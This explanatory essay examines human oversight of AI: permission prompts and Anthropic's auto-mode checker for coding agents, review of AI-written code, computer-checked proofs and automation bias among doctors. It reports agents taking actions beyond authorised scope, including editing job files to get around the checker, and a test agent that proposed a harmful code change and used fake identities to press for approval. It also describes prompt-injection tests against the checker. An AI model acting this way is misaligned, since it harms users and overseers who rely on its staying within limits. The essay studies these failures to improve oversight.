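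Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. A survey cannot establish that inspecting diffs made developers more careful, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

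Those answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. People may sincerely intend to slow down for a deletion, but they have to read the prompt to know that the command deletes something.

### Weighing Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the experiment and used the result to promote a feature. Its article does not include the planted commands or the number of harmless commands the checker blocked in the experiment. That number matters because a checker can catch more harmful commands by blocking more commands overall. An earlier test is reassuring on this point, since the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work.

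A more serious weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no colleagues' work to lose and no particular knowledge of which files mattered. A developer guarding their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the surveys suggest that many developers approve casually in their real work too. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through prompts miss most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence of how well an expert would review a few important commands on a system they know well.

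Anthropic conceded that the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. Even after the experiment, the company recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

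This selection could hide a different result. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions would then affect 0.063% of all manual sessions (0.01 × 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (0.03 × 2.4%), and manual approval would look slightly safer. Without the real flagging rates, nobody can tell which mode caused less harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

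Tests with deliberate attackers are weaker evidence than they first appear. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that the checker missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with no checker, so the test could reveal very little about the checker.

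In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but he noted that the checker missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

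### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In the spring, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that auto mode let through 81% of unsafe actions. The study used 128 requests for ordinary maintenance tasks with deliberately unclear limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs belonging to other people. An answer key listed which jobs, files, services or code branches the agent was allowed to touch for each request. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 had a target outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of them.

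Of the 115 unsafe actions that went through, 51 never reached the checker. When the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead, which had the same effect, and auto mode does not check edits inside the project. Closing this design gap would not have fixed the result, because the checker allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70%). It also blocked 32% of the safe ones.

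In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on three newer tools. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). The researchers found the best explanation for these misses when they looked for the rule that each of the 143 actions had broken. In 132 cases, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, though the user had never said so.

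Ji and colleagues said their answer key mechanically applied the limits in each request. The later count suggests that the key mostly depended on limits the user had left out, which no checker could reliably apply. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, all three checkers missed far fewer of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones.

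| Test of Claude Code's checker | Unsafe actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases from its staff's sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: unclear requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the checker saw | 91 | 70% |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues: unclear requests, newer version | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: repeat on the same requests | 24 | 67% |
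| Yang and colleagues: same actions, limits stated | 24 | 8% |

The rows do not contradict each other. Wiping a disk is dangerous whoever requests it, but deleting one old file is dangerous only if the file belongs to somebody else. The later figures also come from a small sample and an inconsistent checker. Claude Code's checker was run three times on the same 24 actions with the same original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the actions.

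Neither team tested people on these requests, where a human approver should have an advantage. The developer who asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant. Anthropic's testers could not use such knowledge, because they worked on somebody else's project and saw commands that were dangerous in any context.

### Where to ask

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. These figures don't measure how often users catch mistakes, since a plan is more likely than a single command to need changing, and users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better. But the same users evidently do exercise judgement about whether the agent has understood what they want.

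The most common reason developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checker had allowed, it found that in most cases the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user can clarify that, and asking once at the start may be enough for the whole task.

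Stating the limits early also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran the maintenance jobs with the extra sentence, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so there were none for a reviewer to catch. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A real user would have to remember to state the limits, such as that some of the files belong to a colleague.

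General rules written in advance may not help at all. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Yan sees a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Another difference from Yang and colleagues' sentences is that a rule about spending money does not specify what today's task requires. (The comparison is also slightly weaker than it looks, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group.)

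A sensible arrangement would have the person approve the plan and its limits, leave routine commands to the checker, and interrupt the person only for unclear instructions or irreversible actions. Many developers would accept that. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before changes to critical code. None of these studies tested the whole combination, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would have to stop and ask.

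### Measuring approvers with planted errors

Any organisation can copy Anthropic's method of planting requests that an approver should refuse and counting the refusals. Airport security has used a similar test for years. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the image was a test.

Permission prompts are well suited to testing approvers with planted dangerous commands, because the program can display a command without being able to run it. The organisation should also include legitimate requests and count how many the approver refuses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses such a mixture to compare four designs of approval screen, with 80 volunteers each deciding on 12 safe or unsafe requests. The organisation can also give the planted cases to an automatic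 checker and record in a two-by-two table which cases the person and the checker each stop. The table shows whether the person stops anything that the checker misses.

Small tests measure catch rates imprecisely. An approver who stops three of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Anthropic's larger sample, 143 out of 1,053, narrows the range to roughly 12% to 16%. Few employers could plant enough errors to grade one developer fairly, but an employer could pool a team's results and compare early prompts with late ones.

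Planting errors also changes the approver's job by making bad requests more common. People who know that tests are coming may read more carefully, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate may not hold once the tests stop. If the planted commands all look alike, approvers will learn to spot the tests. A catch rate also applies only to the kind of error planted. Anthropic's figure is for commands whose danger is clear from the text. A team worried about agents deleting the wrong person's files would have to plant requests that look routine to anyone who does not know whose files they are.

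## Approving AI-written code that has passed its checks

A developer who approves an agent's commands with little scrutiny can still catch its mistakes later by reviewing the code it produced. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the agent or its user submits the code as a pull request, which shows every line the change would add or remove. Automatic checks usually run first. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then either sends the change back or approves it and merges it into the main copy of the code. The maintainer is therefore reviewing a validated output, one that has already passed automatic checks, and the review is useful only for what those checks don't cover.

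### From request to release

Suppose that a theatre sells tickets online, and its manager asks a coding agent to "cancel unpaid bookings after 24 hours". The agent writes a function that the website will apply to every booking once an hour:

```
def should_cancel(booking, now):
    age = now - booking.created_at
    return not booking.paid and age > timedelta(hours=24)
```

The function returns "cancel" if nobody has paid and the booking is more than 24 hours old. The agent also writes tests for the first three cases below, and the code passes them all.

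| Booking | What the manager wants | What the code does | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, 25 hours old | Cancel | Cancel | Yes |
| Unpaid, 23 hours old | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Paid, 25 hours old | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| School party with 30 days to pay, 25 hours old | Keep | Cancel | No |

The manager was thinking of customers who abandon the payment page. But the theatre also lets schools book first and pay an invoice within 30 days, and the new code cancels every school booking after a day. Tests only check that the code gives the expected answer in the cases somebody thought to try. The agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

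More thorough testing of the same code would not reveal the fault, which is that the code lacks a third condition. The three tests already run every line, and a fourth, for a paid booking 23 hours old, would cover every combination of the two conditions the code contains.

Tests can also miss unusual inputs, even when the agent has understood the request. If the website records times by the local clock, a customer who books at noon on the day before the clocks go forward will lose the booking soon after noon the next day, when only 23 hours have passed. Tests that use dates in June won't reveal this. An awkward design won't make a test fail either. If agents write the number 24 into several parts of the program and the theatre later gives its members 48 hours, a developer will have to find every copy.

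In static analysis, a program examines code without running it. It can establish some facts for every possible input, such as that the function never tries to subtract a date from text. Other static tools look for unused variables or known security mistakes. None of these tools has information about how schools pay.

An AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on it, can look for a wider range of problems. It might well spot the fault with the clocks, and it could find the invoice rules if they appear elsewhere in the project. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did that too, but they also asked what the code was for, discussed its tests and explained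 things to each other.

The projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. The gap does not prove the AI suggestions were worse, since a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague. But the AI suggestions that projects adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did, which is a poor sign for how well the design will last.

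The best evidence about judgement comes from instruction files, the plain-language rules that tell coding agents how to work on a project, which no compiler or test can check. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 valid concerns that reviewers had raised about changes to such files, and gave three AI reviewers the same changes along with the whole project. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. They rarely noticed that a rule was unnecessary, out of date or untrue. These figures do not measure how many bugs an AI reviewer would catch, because reviewing prose differs from reviewing code, and the AI reviewers may have found other valid problems that people had missed. But they suggest that adding an AI reviewer is a poor substitute for asking someone who knows how the theatre works.

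If the human reviewer also approves the change, the theatre releases it, and within the hour the website cancels every unpaid school group booking that is more than a day old.

### What human reviewers add

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how many AI-written code changes pass automatic tests but would fail a human review. It recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to check the solutions. All but 31 of the solutions had passed these tests. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would in their normal work, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

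Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR then scored each model relative to that figure, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

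Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not solve the problem, or solved it but broke something else, even though they had passed the checks.

These reviewers added far more to the automatic check than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, who stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic checker missed. But they also worked under much easier conditions. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The problems were small, and the human solutions changed an average of 17 lines. Bad changes were common, so the maintainers did not have to stay alert through hundreds of good ones.

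METR had no independent record of which changes were bad, and the maintainers rejected a third of the human solutions, which suggests that some rejections were matters of taste. With only 47 human solutions, the 68% acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not reflect that uncertainty. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and none of the models could revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. The exact proportion is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The study is better evidence that people who know a project can find faults that its tests miss.

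Maintainers may also be asked to approve deliberately harmful code. Out-Law reported that in July 2026 an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a harmful change to a public project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. The refusal followed a warning from a student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

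### How closely people review in practice

Outside such studies, reviewers often approve a change without writing anything. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (ICSME 2024) examined five large projects and found that 64.7% of pull requests had reviews with no comments. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me".) The researchers read reviews themselves and found that those without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments. Contributors were also more likely to add code after an approval without comments. In those cases, the final code differed from what the reviewer had approved.

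A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve a change without comment. The researchers looked for harm by counting how often someone reopened the issue that a change was meant to fix, and found no significant difference between the two groups. But that count would miss many faults. In the theatre's case, the manager's request would stay closed, and the first school to complain would open a new request.

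Voss argues in *The Merge Is the Signature* that the approval mark is uninformative, because a project's history records a careful reading, a hurried click and a fully automatic merge in the same way. Anyone who later relies on the history will tend to assume that someone read the code carefully.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review. AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

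People don't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. Among the projects studied that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without a review, compared with 35% of those by people. The researchers' counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people.

The difference was in what people wrote. People addressed other people or discussed the change in 94% of their comments on human-written changes, compared with 66% on agent-written changes. Most of the remaining comments on agent-written changes were commands to an AI agent. The 66% includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm", which the classification did not separate from detailed criticism.

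*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews that help to explain these habits. The researchers spoke to 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code all "looked legit".

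Several of the developers recognised that relying on tests instead of reading the code works only as well as the tests do. But reading the code now takes more work. Developers understand code less well when they did not write it, and an agent that corrects one fault may change something elsewhere, so a careful reviewer has to start again. One interviewee did read and approve every line, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on that person knowing exactly how the code worked. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common either practice is.

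Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one.

Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that people who cannot follow a change often assume it is correct, whereas a cautious reviewer would be less likely to accept it.

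### Three views of what review is for

Spinellis's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* offers an explanation for that result. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or their changes will not work. When an agent has written the change and it has passed its tests, nothing checks whether the reviewer understands it. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they could explain how ordinary devices such as can openers and sewing machines work. Language models make the problem worse because they produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

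Spinellis advises reviewers to be even more vigilant, but a more practical remedy, based on his own argument, is to restore the missing test of understanding. A reviewer could choose an awkward input, predict what the code will do with it and then run the code. A theatre employee who tried a school party would find the fault in a minute. Many reviewers already do something similar. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, about twice the share who said so for human-written changes.

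A second view is that review within a team should now mainly help its members to agree, and that catching faults should come second. ezyang argues this in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, drawing on experience with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For example, language models tend to write overly defensive code, which guards against situations that the rest of the program already rules out. A reviewer could tell the agent to remove the extra checks, but it is better to raise the problem with the colleague who submitted the code. That colleague either did not read it or did not know why the checks were unnecessary, and will submit more of the same until that changes.

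On this view, developers should read and correct the agent's output before asking anyone else to review it, and should throw away code they find hard to understand. In the theatre example, the most valuable result of a review would be the developer learning about school bookings and describing the next task properly. This requires someone with whom the reviewer can reach agreement. In the same survey, 29% of practitioners said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. If an agent submits code on behalf of someone who cannot explain it, the reviewer's explanation may not teach anyone anything.

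The third view is that people should stop reading code line by line. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and for the specification, which describes precisely what the software should do. They could then use the code without reading it. If the requirements changed, they would update the tests and have the AI rewrite all the code.

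This directs people's effort to the question that only they can settle, and a manager who cannot program could have spotted the missing school party in a list of test cases. But the developer made it conditional on somebody being able to guarantee that the specification captures everything the designers want and that the tests are good enough. The theatre's manager did not think of the schools when making the request, and might not have thought of them when writing a specification either. Even good tests try only a limited number of inputs.

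### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proof removes that last limitation because it can cover every possible input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks each step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true. Formal proof is the strongest validation available, so it is a good test of how much work remains for a human approver.

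Part of the human's remaining work is to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

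That slip would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. A version of Fermat's theorem limited to *n* = 4 is much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Something similar happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

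Even reading the statement of a large theorem is a serious job. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Reading that proof at one line per second would take about 16 months without a break.

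Nobody has to do that, because Lean has checked the proof. A person does need to check the statement and the definitions it depends on, which fill about 5,600 lines according to Xena. Reading those at the same impossible speed would take an hour and a half. As of November, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the statement would have been false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could have made the theorem easier to prove, so the proof gives less protection against that kind of mistake.

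An approver also has to be able to run the check. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the work until Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine, where the code compiled.

Lean was much better than people at checking the individual steps. While translating the classification, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correcting, along with many minor errors, in papers that mathematicians had relied on for decades. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for one important result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved it by another route.

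That correction also shows that a checked proof may differ from the written argument it came from. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem is still proved, but someone who approves the written paper because Lean accepted a translation of it has approved an argument that Lean never checked.

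Software raises a further problem, because a program has to run on real machines. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that spread work across several computers and came with computer-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months looking for faults in the proven protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. They did find 16 bugs around them:

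| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven part to the network and disks | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |

These were research prototypes, and three systems are too few to support a general bug rate, but the location of the bugs can help people decide what to review. All 16 were in the connecting code, tools and specifications, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. People do not have to find such bugs by reading alone, since a testing kit that the researchers built could detect 13 of them.

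Proof therefore makes it far more reasonable to leave code unread, as the third view recommends, and it makes mistakes in the specification more serious. An agent could prove that the theatre's website cancels exactly those bookings that are unpaid and more than 24 hours old. The proof would be correct, and the schools would still lose their seats. (Whether a proven theorem was worth proving is a different kind of judgement, which matters more for AI research.)

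### The comparison with a self-driving car

The safety driver in the Tempe crash and the reviewer of AI-written code are both responsible for work done mostly by a machine. Each has some advantages the other lacks.

| | Safety driver in Tempe | Reviewer of AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | She had completed the route 73 times | Unacceptable changes were common in METR's study |
| Passivity | The car continues unless she steps in | The change waits for approval |
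| Time available | Two to four seconds if attentive | Usually minutes to days |
| What the person can see | The hazard itself | Every line, but not always what is missing |
| Whether an error shows at once | Within seconds | Sometimes weeks later |
| Reversibility | None | Easy for the code, harder for its effects |
| Blame | Prosecutors charged her | The history names the approver |

The comparison with image search is likely to become more accurate as faults become rarer. When half of an agent's changes need more work, a reviewer has good reason to read each one. If agents improve until one change in 100 has a serious fault, reviewers will be in the same position as the people who missed 30% of targets when only one image in 100 contained one.

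The comparison with a safety driver is weakest on time and passivity, because a reviewer can stop, run the code on a school booking and look at the result, while a driver cannot pause traffic to test how the car would respond if a pedestrian stepped out. But an approval button doesn't require the reviewer to run anything, and a reviewer with 20 changes waiting may have little time for each.

The driver's hazard, a woman crossing a lit road, was obvious, but the theatre's three lines of code look fine. A reviewer could study them closely and still approve them, so remedies that suit drivers, such as cameras that detect a wandering gaze, would do little here. Choosing a reviewer who knows about the school bookings would help much more.

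Delay makes this harder to correct. Drivers learn almost immediately that they have missed something, but the theatre's reviewer may not find out until a teacher telephones, or until 60 children arrive to find other people in their seats. By then the reviewer may have approved many more changes in the same way. Restoring the old code takes minutes, but the theatre cannot easily take back tickets it has sold to someone else.

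Voss proposes that teams agree in advance that whoever approves a change is the person named if it fails. This is fair if the reviewer had the time and knowledge to examine the change. But if the team sends reviewers more code than they can read, the rule makes them Elish's moral crumple zones. To distinguish the two situations afterwards, an investigator would need a record of how long the reviewer had and which cases they tried, which an approval mark doesn't provide.

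## Doctors working with an AI that starts to fail

The theatre's code was wrong from the day it went live, but a system can also work well for months and then begin to fail because of a technical error, a cyberattack or patients unlike those in its training data. Hospitals rely on doctors to notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by giving 48 people with medical training an AI for classifying heart sounds and then making it steadily worse.

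### The heart-sound experiment

The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and they saw two pictures of the sound and a few facts about the patient, such as sex and age group.

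The AI's answer was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand to control how many were wrong. It classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the pictures and sound also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something had broken.

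With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected its answer, and they caught 58% of its errors. That is far more than the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, but participants would have caught about 50% by tossing a coin.

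Half the participants classified each sound both before and after seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed stable across the four blocks. The AI's advice therefore caused the drop in accuracy, since the later sounds were not noticeably harder and the mismatched pictures did not confuse people much by themselves.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did not beat the AI, which would have scored 90% alone. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it.

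After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The final failure should have been visible even without knowing the right answers. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If each case has two possible answers, the doctor and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right.

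| Block | AI's accuracy | Disagreements to expect in ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 8.0 |

Nobody could detect the change from the second block to the third, but disagreeing with the AI in eight cases out of ten ought to alarm a doctor. However, a doctor can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong. If the AI were 96% accurate, it would be right and this doctor wrong in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.20), while the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in only 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80), so the doctor would have good reason to give way, at odds of six to one. But those figures also imply that the two would disagree in only about 22% of cases. Hardly anyone keeps count of disagreements, but a doctor who did would eventually have had to doubt the 96% figure.

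The experiment was a laboratory task. Participants had no patient to examine, no pulse or blood pressure and no colleague to ask, so there is reason to expect better detection in a clinic, where doctors have that information. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI also collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order. Real faults may be subtle or come and go, which would make them harder to notice than total failure.

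### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One group of 24 participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy that psychologists call cognitive forcing. People who see an answer early tend to anchor on it, looking for evidence that supports it and ending their search sooner. A doctor who has to commit to a classification first must listen properly and form a hypothesis, and the AI's answer then serves as a second opinion. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to override more wrong answers than the 24 participants who saw the AI's answer first, and to adjust their trust in the AI better.

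They did neither. Averaged over the four blocks, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, 52% of the final answers from the group that decided first were correct, against 65% for the other group. Some of the doctors who decided first disagreed with the AI in that block and then switched to its answer. Anyone who initially disagreed with it was right, so every switch replaced a correct classification with a wrong one.

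Their confidence ratings may explain why. As the AI got worse, this group became less sure of its first answers, even though they were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, deciding first could even do harm, because it makes each disagreement explicit to someone inclined to blame themselves for it.

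The gap between 52% and 65% amounts to little more than one sound in ten per person, and the spread of the scores gives it a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The two groups may therefore have been equally good in that block. Deciding first was supposed to help, but a large benefit is unlikely.

There are still reasons to record a doctor's first answer. It may help to preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes some time. It also lets the hospital count how often doctors disagree with the AI. If disagreements rose from three in ten cases to eight in ten, a simple program could raise an alarm, even if every doctor privately blamed themselves for the disagreement. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can watch patterns across many patients, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure. Neely (2026), in *A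 human in the loop is not a control*, also recommends that organisations set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person.

### Wrong suggestions in earlier studies

Radiologists had shown similar deference three years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

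| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. Even so, the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time, which makes it hard to dismiss automation bias as a beginner's mistake.

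Experience may protect better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings per group is few, but the result makes sense because a false alarm directs experts to a blood vessel that they can recognise as normal.

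When an AI misses a cancer, it marks nothing for the mammogram reader to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly marked some cancer cases as clear. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also settled on those images less often and for shorter periods. The AI's answer had made them search less carefully, so they had less chance of finding evidence that it was wrong.

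The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that, after the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each AI output and teaching them how the system reasons. Later evidence on both proposals is discouraging.

### When overriding lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The AI's explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

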